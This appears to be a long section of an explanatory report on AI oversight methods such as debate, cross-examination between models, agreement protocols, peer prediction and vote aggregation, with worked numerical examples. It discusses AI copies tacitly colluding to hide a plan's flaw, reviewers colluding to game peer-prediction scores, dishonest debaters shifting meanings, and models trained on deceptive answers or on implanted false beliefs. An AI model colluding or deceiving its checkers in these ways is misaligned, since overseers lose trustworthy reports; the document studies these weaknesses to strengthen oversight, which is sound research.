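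Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two of the four stories with the other two, and one pair may have been easier to solve. Judges who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Asking every judge to look for such evidence might help, although people who already reason well may be more likely to mention it.

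### Copies or different systems

Another worry is that copies may find it easy to cooperate. Under the rules of debate, the two sides gain nothing by cooperating, because one side's win is the other's loss. But if both also care about something besides winning, such as getting people to approve a plan they both favour, each could avoid mentioning the plan's worst flaw and expect the other to do the same. Copies would have good reason to expect this of each other, and they would not need to communicate.

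The researcher Eric Drexler replies to worries of this kind that people can assign the roles to systems with different training, knowledge and aims, which makes unspoken cooperation harder to sustain. This is a reasonable reply. Using different systems would also help with shared errors, though only partly, because different models still make many of the same mistakes. If one system is weaker, however, it misses flaws in its opponent's arguments for lack of skill.

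The recent experiments don't settle whether the two debaters should be the same model or different ones. Elasky, Kenton and Carro, each working with colleagues, used one model for both sides in their main tests. In preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not train alongside the model they criticised did no better than having no critic. That result favours an opponent that keeps up with its counterpart, which a different model could also do if it trained at the same time.

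A fair comparison would give the same wrong answers to a copy of the system that produced them and to a different but equally skilled model, then count how many flaws each finds. Someone choosing a critic can run a small version of this test. The count should cover only answers the first system got wrong, because a critic can have high overall accuracy while missing most errors. If 80% of the answers are correct, a critic that accepts all of those and catches only a fifth of the wrong ones is still right 84% of the time.

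## Cross-examination of one model by another

A critic in a debate has to find the flaw in the answer it is given. A cross-examiner can also ask further questions and look for contradictions, as in the earlier example of the composer's opera.

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, turned this idea into a test for factual errors. One model, the examinee, makes a claim. Another, the examiner, questions it in three stages:

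1. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions, which the examinee answers one at a time.
2. The examiner reads the answers and asks follow-up questions until it has no more, for at most five turns.
3. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, the claim counts as rejected.

In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the examinee answered Hymenaeus and called Hera the goddess of marriage. The examiner concluded that the first claim was wrong.

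### What the 2023 experiment found

Cohen and colleagues used ChatGPT, GPT-3 and the much smaller LLaMA-7B. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four datasets of simple facts (LAMA and PopQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and real users' questions (Natural Questions). ChatGPT and GPT-3 each examined their own claims, with separate prompts for the examiner and the examinee, and ChatGPT also examined LLaMA's claims.

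The table gives the results for verdicts decided by a vote across three examinations of each claim. The first figure is precision, the share of rejected claims that were false. The second is recall, the share of false claims that the examiner rejected.

| Examiner and examinee | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and ChatGPT | 86.6% / 75.8% | 84.5% / 80.8% | 82.3% / 76.1% | 87.0% / 84.0% |
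| GPT-3 and GPT-3 | 80.7% / 77.9% | 83.1% / 72.1% | 79.3% / 76.8% | 82.2% / 71.4% |
| ChatGPT and LLaMA | 82.9% / 73.9% | 80.3% / 76.8% | 83.7% / 74.2% | 88.3% / 77.4% |

Only 45.6% of ChatGPT's claims on PopQA were correct. At the rates in the table, if ChatGPT examined 1,000 of them, it would reject 457 of the 544 false claims and 68 of the 456 correct ones. About 18% of the claims it accepted would still be false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure exposed only 18% to 36% of its false claims, depending on the collection.

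These results don't show whether a different model makes a better examiner than a copy, because the two never examined the same claims. Some rejections also happened without a contradiction, since 9% to 15% of examinations ended without a clear verdict.

Cohen and colleagues considered the follow-up questions important because GPT-3's F1 score was 6 to 10 points lower without them than with the vote of three examinations. However, a single examination with follow-up questions scored only 0.2 to 3.9 points higher than the version without them, so the vote may account for more of the difference.

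All three models are long out of date, and no later study seems to have repeated the full experiment with current ones. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still uses the experiment as the main example of one model questioning another. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) tested only the quality of the questions. In its best version, which used Llama-3, at least two evaluators gave top marks to 45% of the follow-up questions, but 30% were failures.

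### Stable and unstable errors

An error is unstable if the model's other answers contradict it, and stable if they are all consistent with it. Looking for contradictions can expose only unstable errors.

Suppose a model makes 100 false claims. Under questioning, it contradicts itself about 60 of them and answers consistently about the other 40. An examiner that detects 80% of contradictions catches 48 of the false claims, and one that detects 95% catches 57. Looking for contradictions can't catch the other 40, however long the questioning lasts.

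Cohen and colleagues also prompted the models to answer questions falsely. ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of its deliberately false answers, compared with 76% to 84% of its ordinary errors. One would expect this difference if ChatGPT could often have answered those questions correctly, since its replies under cross-examination would then contradict the false answers.

Ordinary errors can come with other errors that support them. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. Under questioning, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner, which is true of a cube.

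A question about faces might have exposed the mistake. Eight corners with three edges each make 12 edges, since every edge joins two corners. In a solid of this kind, corners minus edges plus faces must equal 2. If the model had correctly answered that an octahedron has eight faces, the result would have been 4, and the examiner would have found a contradiction. If it had answered six, its answers would have been consistent with each other because they would have described a cube.

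Larger models do not seem to make fewer stable errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error stable if 15 further answers to the same question all meant the same as the first. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer unstable errors, but about as many stable ones or slightly more.

If unstable errors keep falling faster than stable ones, cross-examination will catch a shrinking share of errors. Suppose an examiner detects 80% of contradictions, which only unstable errors produce. If a model makes 60 unstable errors and 40 stable ones, the examiner catches 48 of 100, or 48%. If an improved model makes 30 unstable errors but still makes 40 stable ones, the examiner catches 24 of 70, or 34%.

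In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of how newer models respond to such questioning. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to hold false beliefs. For example, they mixed ordinary web text with 40,000 made-up documents implying that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Claude 4 Sonnet then spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing that the belief was false.

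Most of the trained beliefs survived, and the models often tried to persuade Claude instead. Beliefs that came only from an instruction in the prompt often collapsed, much like ChatGPT's invented answers. Trained beliefs in blatant falsehoods were also more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

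Slocum and colleagues measured whether the model gave up its belief, not whether Claude could tell that the belief was false. They also wrote training documents that supported one another, so beliefs that a model acquires by accident may be less consistent.

### Asking again and asking another model

A simpler way to look for inconsistency is to ask the same question several times. *OpenHalDet* (2026) describes one such method, SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether a model's other answers support or contradict its main one. Another method, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

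H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where each p is the share of answers in one group. If ten answers all mean the same, H is 0. If they split five, three and two among three meanings, H is about 1.03, a warning that the model may be guessing.

Tan and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on unstable errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on stable ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because stable errors always produce identical answers, while correct answers sometimes vary.

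Asking the model to judge its own answer did somewhat better on stable errors, scoring 0.53 to 0.75, but this was still below its 0.67 to 0.85 on unstable errors.

A model can often repeat the same wrong answer to a hard question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* collected 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each of its graduate-level science questions. In 77% of these sets of 50, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those sets the agreed answer was wrong. Some of this agreement came from the order of the answer options. In a smaller test that shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of questions.

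A model can make the same error every time someone repeats a question, yet not make it when someone changes the question. Cross-examination can therefore expose errors that repeated sampling misses, since a good examiner asks varied questions.

A second model's answers provide information that repeated answers from the first model cannot. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 pairs from five older models. They first compared ten answers from one model with each other, then also with ten answers from a second model. When the second model was Llama-3-70B, AUROC rose by an average of 0.10 on two question sets and 0.07 on a third.

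More answers from the first model would probably not have produced the same gain. Existing methods already did nearly as well as a neural network that Xue and colleagues trained to extract as much as possible from the first model's consistency. The strength of the second model, Llama-3-70B, explains part of the gain, but weaker second models helped too.

To reduce computation, Xue and colleagues also tried consulting the second model only when the first model's consistency was neither very high nor very low. This method accepts very consistent answers unchecked, so it misses errors that the first model makes consistently. To keep 95% of the gain, they still had to consult the second model on 72% to 86.5% of questions, depending on the question set.

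The second model helps only if it doesn't make the same stable error as the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B made the same stable error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. This is encouraging, but Llama was five times as large as Qwen, and the figure leaves out questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer only some of the time.

Tan and colleagues also trained detectors on models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For stable errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a detector that read only that model's activations had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a second model raised it:

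| Second model | Same family (Qwen) | Different family (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.836 | 0.845 |
| 70 or 72 billion parameters | 0.869 | 0.879 |

The second model's size mattered more than its family. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) used smaller models and found that an outside model could locate the start of a false passage at least as well as the model that wrote it, though the paper stresses that its evidence is limited.

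An option that takes less compute is to have the second model read the answer and measure how low a probability it assigns to the wording. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses this method, which needs no new answers from either model, and recommends it as a complement to repeated sampling.

### An examiner with the same false belief

A contradiction shows that at least one of two statements is false, but not which one. Suppose a model claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia, then correctly answers that the national parliament sits in Canberra. An examiner that also believes Sydney is the capital may treat the correct answer as the mistake and accept the false claim. If the model had instead said that Canberra is the capital, the same examiner might have rejected that true claim.

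In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answers in a key with wrong ones and instructed 13 models to mark by the key. The models often rejected answers that matched the key but conflicted with their own knowledge. On science questions, GPT-4o's marking was 98.5% accurate with the original key but 49.8% accurate when the key contained randomly chosen wrong answers.

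In those tests the models were right about the facts and the key was wrong. When the key instead contained a model's own false answer, the model marked about as accurately as with the original key. A model's beliefs therefore seem to influence its marking whether or not they are true, so an examiner with a false belief could well reject a correct answer.

Newer models may be better at setting their own beliefs aside. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. On the science questions, a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests the problem may instead get worse with models such as GPT-5.2, but its evidence comes from how the model handled conflicting information in other tasks, not from its verdicts as a judge.

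As a precaution, the examiner can list the conflicting answers and leave the judgment to someone who can look up the facts. In the first Sydney case, the reader would see both statements and could check them.

### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

In Cohen and colleagues' procedure, the examinee sees its claim and its earlier answers, which helps it give consistent answers. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano proposed a debate rule that removes this advantage. A debater may question an earlier copy of its opponent that has not seen the later argument, and show the answer to the judge.

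Cross-examination was proposed after researchers watched people debate physics questions. In those debates, the dishonest side could use an ambiguous term and decide what it meant only after hearing the objection.

Suppose Alice claims there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says three are between 0 and 5, and two are between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the first figure, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each list looks right by itself, but she has counted 5 twice by changing the meaning of "between".

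Under the rule, Bob first asks an earlier copy of Alice which range includes 5. The copy doesn't know which figure he will challenge, and each possible answer gives him something to attack:

- If 5 is only in the lower range, the upper range contains one prime, not two.
- If 5 is only in the upper range, the lower range contains two primes, not three.
- If 5 is in both, Alice can't simply add the two figures.

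If Alice later uses a different meaning, Bob can show the judge the copy's answer.

The rule works because the copy has the same weights, instructions and record of the debate as Alice. It gives the answer she would have given at that point, so its answer counts as her own. If Bob had questioned a different model, Alice could say that it had misunderstood her.

In theory, the rule extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class of problems, NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. The proof assumes that each debater knows how the other would answer. Real copies may not know this, because each may spend its effort on its own side. Barnes and Christiano found the rule promising in several practical examples, but they did not report success rates.

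The copy's answer no longer counts as Alice's own if the two differ in a relevant way. The copy may run on a different version of the model, or lack the notes in which Alice defined her terms. Alice may also have changed her mind for a good reason, such as evidence that Bob presented after the copy was made.

Randomness can also make an honest debater look inconsistent. Suppose Alice has never settled some minor detail and would answer yes to a question about it 60% of the time. Two copies of her would then disagree 48% of the time, and Bob could present this as evidence of dishonesty. Questioning many copies would show that she is undecided, but a dishonest debater might also give vague or varying answers to avoid committing to a position.

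The rule doesn't catch an honest mistake that Alice makes every time. If she believes that 9 is prime, she will count 2, 3 and 5 in the lower range and 7 and 9 in the upper one. Her earlier copies will give the same lists, so the total will be five however often Bob asks. If Bob is also a copy of Alice, he may agree with her.

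## Aumann's agreement theorem and peer prediction

Barnes and Christiano's proof assumes that each debater knows how the other would answer. Aumann's agreement theorem, which is older, depends on a similar assumption. It concerns two agents who have seen different evidence about a question and tell each other only how probable they think the answer is.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that the two agents must have equal estimates if three conditions hold:

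- They have a common prior, meaning that they gave everything the same probabilities before either saw any evidence.
- They update by Bayes' rule, which here means ruling out whatever their evidence excludes and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest, and they report the result honestly.
- Their current estimates are common knowledge. Each knows both estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

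Aumann's example uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. One agent sees a toss land heads and estimates a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss. The other sees a different toss land tails and estimates 1/3. When they exchange estimates, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

The first estimates would also be 2/3 and 1/3 if one agent had seen three heads in four tosses and the other had seen one. So an agent can't tell from the other's estimate how much evidence is behind it, or whether that evidence is new. If both agents saw the same toss land heads, both should stay at 2/3. But if each wrongly believes the other saw a separate toss, both move to 3/4, as if there had been two heads. Two copies of a language model that have read the same web page could make this mistake when they compare answers.

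Common knowledge requires more than each agent knowing the other's estimate. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, w, x, y and z. One agent can tell {w, x} from {y, z}, and the other can tell only whether the state is z. Both estimate the probability that the state is either w or z. When the state is w, the first agent's estimate is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. If the second agent still announces its 1/3, it becomes common knowledge that the state is not z, so the first agent would now answer 0 if the state were y. When the first agent repeats 1/2, the second rules out y and moves to 1/2 as well.

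### An exchange of estimates

Agents can reach common knowledge by taking turns announcing their estimates. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall their 1982 proof that the estimates eventually stop changing and are then equal, if the number of possible states is finite.

Suppose there are nine equally likely states, and Alice and Bob want to know whether the state is 3 or 4. Each can narrow the state down only to a group:

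- Alice: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}
- Bob: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}

Each knows how the other's groups are divided. The true state is 1, so Alice is in her first group and Bob in his.

| Announcement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | States 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 |
| Bob: 1/2 | States 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 |
| Alice: 1/3 | State 4, where she would now have said 1 |
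| Bob: 1/3 | Nothing more |

Bob and Alice already knew what the first two announcements ruled out. But without those announcements, Alice would have said 1/3 in state 4 too. After them, she would not, so when she says 1/3 again, Bob can rule out state 4. He then moves to the estimate they would have reached by pooling their information.

Aumann's proof shows why two agents with a common prior must have equal estimates of an event's probability once those estimates are common knowledge. Both agents then know that the true state lies in a certain set, and neither agent's estimate varies within that set. The set is made up of groups of states that Alice cannot tell apart. If her estimate is 1/3 in every group, the event's probability given the whole set is also 1/3. Bob has the same prior, so the same reasoning applied to his groups shows that his estimate must also be 1/3.

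### A wrong prior and a wrong model of the other

Suppose that Alice and Bob both wrongly give state 3 double weight. Alice's estimate is then 1/2 in her first group, 1/3 in her second and 0 in her third. When she announces 1/2, Bob knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and he moves to 1/2 too. They agree after one announcement instead of three, but on 1/2 instead of 1/3. They still meet all of Aumann's conditions, because the theorem requires their priors to be the same, not correct.

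The result is worse if only Bob gives state 3 double weight and he assumes that Alice does too. When she says 1/3, he infers that the state is 4, 5 or 6, because he thinks she would say 1/3 only in those states. He already knows that the state is between 1 and 4, so he concludes that it is 4. He is certain that the answer is yes although it is no, and he has heard nothing that suggests a mistake.

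Bob could instead have the right prior but assume that Alice's information is divided like his own. Under that assumption she could announce only 1/2 or 0, so he gives her actual announcement of 1/3 zero probability, and Bayes' rule doesn't define how to update on it. If he ignores her announcements, he stays at 1/2 and she stays at 1/3, however long they continue. In this case, Bob can at least tell from her 1/3 that his model of her is wrong.

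*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) points out that messages are useless between agents who don't know what the other would know in each possible state of the world. The usual theoretical solution is to include the agents' own minds in the description of each state, so that each agent has this knowledge. That amounts to giving each agent a correct model of the other, which a checker reading the output of another company's model doesn't have.

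Copies of an AI system don't automatically meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem. *Agreeing to Disagree* leaves some assumptions unstated, and *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) sets out four of them. For example, the agents must have common knowledge of which prior they share and of the fact that each updates it by Bayes' rule. Two copies of a language model might have nearly the same prior without either being able to rely on that.

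The estimates alone don't reveal whether the agents are reasoning well. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite series of estimates could come from two ideal Bayesians, as long as neither contradicts the other's claim to be certain. For example, two such agents could both say 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4. Early agreement may therefore be temporary, and a sudden change of mind isn't by itself a sign of bad reasoning.

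### How long agreement takes and how accurate it is

Aumann's theorem sets no limit on how long an exchange might take. Aaronson showed that two ideal agents come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1 / (δε²)

announcements, however much each of them knows. For example, 64 announcements are enough to come within 0.25 with probability 75%, and 1,000 are enough to come within 0.1 with probability 90%.

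The proof tracks the average squared estimate, which can't exceed 1 because every estimate is between 0 and 1. While the probability that the agents disagree by more than ε is above δ, each announcement raises this average by more than δε², so this can happen fewer than 1/(δε²) times. If the prior is correct, the expected squared error falls by the same amount, so resolving a disagreement also makes the agents more accurate on average. But the probabilities in the result come from the agents' own prior, and if it is wrong, they may wrongly expect to agree soon.

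Ideal agents behave quite differently from people. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob estimates a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice announces an estimate of 90%. If both are ideal agents, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, rather than a number between their two estimates.

Reaching agreement doesn't guarantee that the agents have combined what they know. Two agents who ignored all their evidence and always gave a probability of 1/2 would agree without communicating. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same can happen to ideal agents. In a version of its example, Alice and Bob each see a different toss of a fair coin and want to know whether the two tosses differ. Each gives a probability of 1/2 whatever they saw, so they agree at once and learn nothing. If they told each other what they saw, they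 would know the answer.

Agreement does lead to accuracy when the agents' information meets a condition that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls rectangle substitutes. Roughly, each agent's information must be less valuable to someone who already has the other's. The coin tosses are the opposite case, because each is worthless alone but decisive when combined with the other. Agents whose information meets the condition also remain in near agreement once they reach it.

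Agents that agree early may later disagree. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) constructs cases in which each agent observes one of k values and the number of rounds before agreement is final grows in proportion to k. With a million possible values, an agent could send its observation in only 20 bits. The paper also finds that agreement becomes less reliable as information is split among more agents. Systems that check each other should therefore share their evidence when they can, instead of trading verdicts.

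### Calibration in place of a common prior

Nobody can inspect a language model's prior, and ideal updating would take far too much computation. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces assumptions about both with a requirement on the agents' record over many cases. In its protocol, a doctor and a model might take turns predicting whether a patient will recover until their predictions are within ε of each other. Both then learn the outcome and go on to the next patient.

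A forecaster is calibrated if events that it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Conversation calibration also takes account of the other party's last prediction. For instance, among the cases where the doctor predicted 40% and the model replied with 60%, the patient must recover 60% of the time. In general, for each round and every pair of values v and v′,

sum of (p − y) = 0

over the cases where the model predicts p = v just after the doctor predicts v′. Here y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. The doctor must meet the same condition with the roles reversed.

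If both parties meet this condition, then over a long enough series of cases, their predictions come within ε of each other in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the cases, after at most 1/(δε²) rounds. This matches Aaronson's bound but doesn't require a common prior. In those cases, their final predictions also have a lower squared error than either party's initial ones, and longer conversations reduce the error more. An efficient algorithm can adjust an existing model's predictions so that it approximately meets the condition.

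Conversation calibration lets a checker avoid projection by learning from past cases how often its counterpart's statements turn out to be true. Suppose 60% of the things a counterpart called "probably safe" turned out to be safe. A calibrated checker with no other information would take the phrase to mean a 60% chance of safety, even if the checker itself would use the phrase only when it was 95% confident.

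However, two calibrated systems can lack the same information. Suppose they review 100 leases and both give each lease a 5% chance of containing a void clause. Five do, all because of a new law that neither system knows about. Both systems are perfectly calibrated and agree at once, but they can't tell which five leases are affected. The method also needs outcomes to learn from, so it can't help with questions whose answers nobody finds out.

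In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues examine when such a conversation makes good use of both parties' information. They compare its predictions with those of the best rule in a chosen class of rules that can use all the information at once. They require that whenever a rule in this class beats a constant guess, some rule using only one party's information also beats that guess, if only slightly. The parties' average squared error over many cases then approaches that of the best rule, or is lower.

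Suppose a repair bill is the cost of parts, which one party knows, plus the cost of labour, which the other knows. By exchanging predictions of the total, they can eventually predict it as well as the best linear formula that uses both figures. This guarantee always holds for linear formulas, but such formulas can't express every relationship. For example, no linear formula predicts whether two coin tosses differ, so parties who each know one toss are only guaranteed to do as well as if they always guessed 1/2.

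Collina and colleagues suggest that their framework could help explain why language models reach consensus in discussion. But the usual discussion protocols don't require calibration, so the framework's guarantees don't apply to them.

### Scoring answers without an answer key

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, scores each person's answer by how well it predicts someone else's. It can be used when nobody will learn the right answers, and it is meant to reward people for reporting what they really think.

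Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it for language models. A third model, called the expert, estimates how likely one system's answer b is, first without seeing another system's answer a and then after seeing it. The score for a is

ln P(b | a) − ln P(b).

Suppose half of all programs contain a bug, and two reviewers who work independently are each right 80% of the time. If one finds a bug, the other also reports one with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A reviewer's report scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if the other's matches it and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if not. If the other reviewer is honest, the average scores are:

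| What the reviewer does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.07 |
| Reports "no bug" without looking | −0.07 |
| Reports the opposite of what she found | −0.21 |

Qiu and colleagues' version has a similar guarantee. If all participants and experts share a prior, none of them can gain by being the only one to stop reporting honestly. With different priors this still holds approximately, provided there are many participants and experts and their priors come from the same population.

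An honest answer here is the one a system actually reached, even if it is wrong. Suppose the two reviewers are copies that always reach the same verdict, and they report a bug in half of the programs. Each report then predicts the other perfectly, so both reviewers score ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 on every program, including those where both missed the bug. A common prior is easier to assume for copies than for different models, but copies are also the most likely to share errors, and shared errors score as high as shared right answers.

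Reviewers can also gain by colluding. If both always report "no bug" and the expert's predictions don't account for this, each scores 0.31 every time, more than four times the average for honest reporting. An expert that did account for it would predict "no bug" with certainty from the start, and each reviewer would score 0. Qiu and colleagues have only initial results on collusion and consider it an open problem.

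Their experiments mostly support the method. In one, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The answers came from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was about 60 times smaller. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

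In another test, the participants were copies of one model, some instructed to be honest and others to deceive. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the size of an ordinary judge, its ratings distinguished the two groups less accurately than random guessing. Peer prediction worked well even when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. This may be because the expert only has to know which answers make the others more likely, not which answer is right.

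These tests measured how well the method exposes deception, not how well it exposes an honest mistake that all the copies make.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) uses a second piece of information. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k receives an information score of

ln(xₖ / yₖ),

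where xₖ is the share of respondents who gave that answer and yₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. The score is positive if the answer is more common than people expected. Respondents also receive a prediction score, the sum of xₖ ln(pₖ / xₖ) over all answers, where pₖ is the respondent's own prediction. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

In 2017 Prelec and colleagues used the same idea to choose between answers. Their rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose share of the vote most exceeds its predicted share. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes, but the average prediction is that 75% will. "No" gets 35% of the vote compared with a predicted 25%, so the rule selects "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

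The rule can overturn a majority because people who know the right answer often also know that others get it wrong. Suppose 65% of people answer yes. They expect 82% of people to say yes, and those who answer no still expect 62% to do so. The average prediction is then 0.65 × 82% + 0.35 × 62% = 75%, ten points above the actual vote.

The "surprisingly popular" rule can't select an answer if respondents predict that everyone else will answer as they did. Suppose 65 of 100 copies of a model answer yes and 35 answer no, and each copy predicts that all the others will give its own answer. The average prediction is then also 65% yes, so neither answer is more popular than predicted.

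Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, calculate the predictions instead of asking the models for them. They use the models' answers to many questions to estimate how likely one model is to give each possible answer, given another model's answer, without needing to know the right answers. An answer's lead is the number of votes it receives minus the number predicted.

For equally accurate models answering yes/no questions with the options in random order, the lead simplifies to

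lead = (1 − m) × (votes for − votes against),

where m is how often two models give the same answer. If four of five models answer yes and m is 0.68, the lead for yes is 0.32 × 3 = 0.96. Since 1 − m can't be negative, this version of the rule never overturns a majority. For copies that always agree, m is 1 and the lead is 0.

Ai and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the rule doesn't give the right answer a larger expected lead than majority voting does. They say this is because language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds, which leaves the rule less to correct. The formula suggests another reason. People who know about Harrisburg predict answers to that particular question, whereas m is an average over all questions and can't be used to identify the misleading ones.

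The results were better when Ai and colleagues changed the rule to amplify the prediction bias instead of correcting for it. They report that this version, called Inverse Surprising Popularity, consistently beat majority voting on chatbot preferences, exam questions and a maternal health dataset. The best results came from using the pattern of agreement to estimate each model's accuracy, x, and then weighting its vote by

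ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

on questions with K options. On yes/no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39 and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so one strong model can outvote three weak ones.

These weights are the best possible if the models' accuracies are known and their errors are independent given the right answer. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to cases where errors aren't independent, and the real models' errors in the experiments probably weren't independent either. But estimating accuracy from agreement can mistake shared errors for accuracy, which is the same risk the Dawid–Skene method carries in Kohli's tests.

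## AI systems that predict a counterpart from themselves

Bob went wrong in his exchange with Alice because he assumed that she shared his prior. A language model can make a similar mistake by assuming that its counterpart has the same goals or information as it does.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, looked for projection in negotiations where they knew what each side wanted. They created 40 scenarios, either job offers or supplier contracts, with five issues to settle in each. Each side had its own private table that divided 100 points among the issues. Some issues mattered much more to one side than to the other, so both could gain by trading concessions. On one issue, both sides wanted the same outcome and only had to notice it. For example, a candidate and an employer might both prefer an early start date.

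Models from two families held 160 negotiations and reached a deal in 154 of them, after about six turns on average. The transcripts read well, but 153 of the deals could have been better for one side without being worse for the other. The average deal lost 20.5% of the points the two sides could have had between them, and 118 deals missed the outcome that both sides wanted. Choosing at random among the deals acceptable to both would have lost slightly more points (24.1%) and missed the shared outcome about as often. Deception doesn't explain most of the loss, which was 21.6% when the instructions allowed the models to misrepresent their priorities and 19.5% when they didn't.

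### Same transcript, different interests

Li and colleagues then used the transcripts in 2,880 tests of a single model, the reader. In each test, the reader saw a transcript and a points table of its own, and in most tests it had to report one negotiator's priorities. For the main comparison, the prompt described the reader as an outsider with an interest in deals of this kind. The transcript stayed the same, and only the reader's table changed.

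| Reader's own table | Top priority named correctly |
|---|---|
| Same as the negotiator's | 66.6% |
| Control version | 53.8% |
| Reverse of the negotiator's | 51.6% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A reader that relied only on the transcript would have given the same answers regardless of its own table, so the 15-point difference between the first and last rows (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 19.1) is evidence of projection. When the tables matched, the reader was right more often because its own top priority happened to be the correct answer, not because it understood the negotiator better.

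A simple calculation reproduces both figures. Suppose the reader names its own top priority in 15% of cases and otherwise relies on the transcript, which gives it the right answer 60.7% of the time. It is then right in 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.607 = 66.6% of cases when the tables match, and in 0.85 × 0.607 = 51.6% when they are reversed.

Using oneself as a guide is sometimes reasonable. If most people in a town like the same food, a resident can guess a stranger's taste from her own. But the reader had no reason to think that its table resembled the negotiator's. Projection would have misled the negotiators themselves, because the two sides had different top priorities in every scenario.

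Projection can make a test of mutual understanding too easy. This reader would score 63.6% on a test in which 80% of the pairs had matching priorities and the rest had reversed ones. It would score 54.6% if only 20% matched, even though it reads transcripts equally well in both tests. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for pairs with similar and opposed preferences. A test in which a model interprets only its own copies may contain few opposed pairs, so a high score would be a poor guide to how well the model understands anyone else.

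The reader's stated confidence was little help in deciding which answers to check, because it was almost the same for right and wrong answers. It averaged 0.537 when the reader named the right priority and 0.520 when it named a wrong one, and it always stayed between 0.35 and 0.65. Average confidence was close to the reader's actual accuracy of roughly 54%.

The negotiator's tone and seniority had less effect than the reader's own interests. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in an accommodating tone instead of an assertive one lowered the reader's accuracy from 52.5% to 47.2%. Describing the negotiator as senior or junior did not change accuracy, although the reader predicted that a senior negotiator would hold out for about one point more.

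The reader model also had to predict, from one negotiator's position, what the other side believed about that negotiator's priorities. Its predictions matched the other side's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was itself right only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that models follow the conversation better than they follow what the speakers are thinking. But the same model supplied both the prediction and the reported belief, so some of the agreement could come from it making the same mistake twice, as when the Hanabi observers all misread a teammate.

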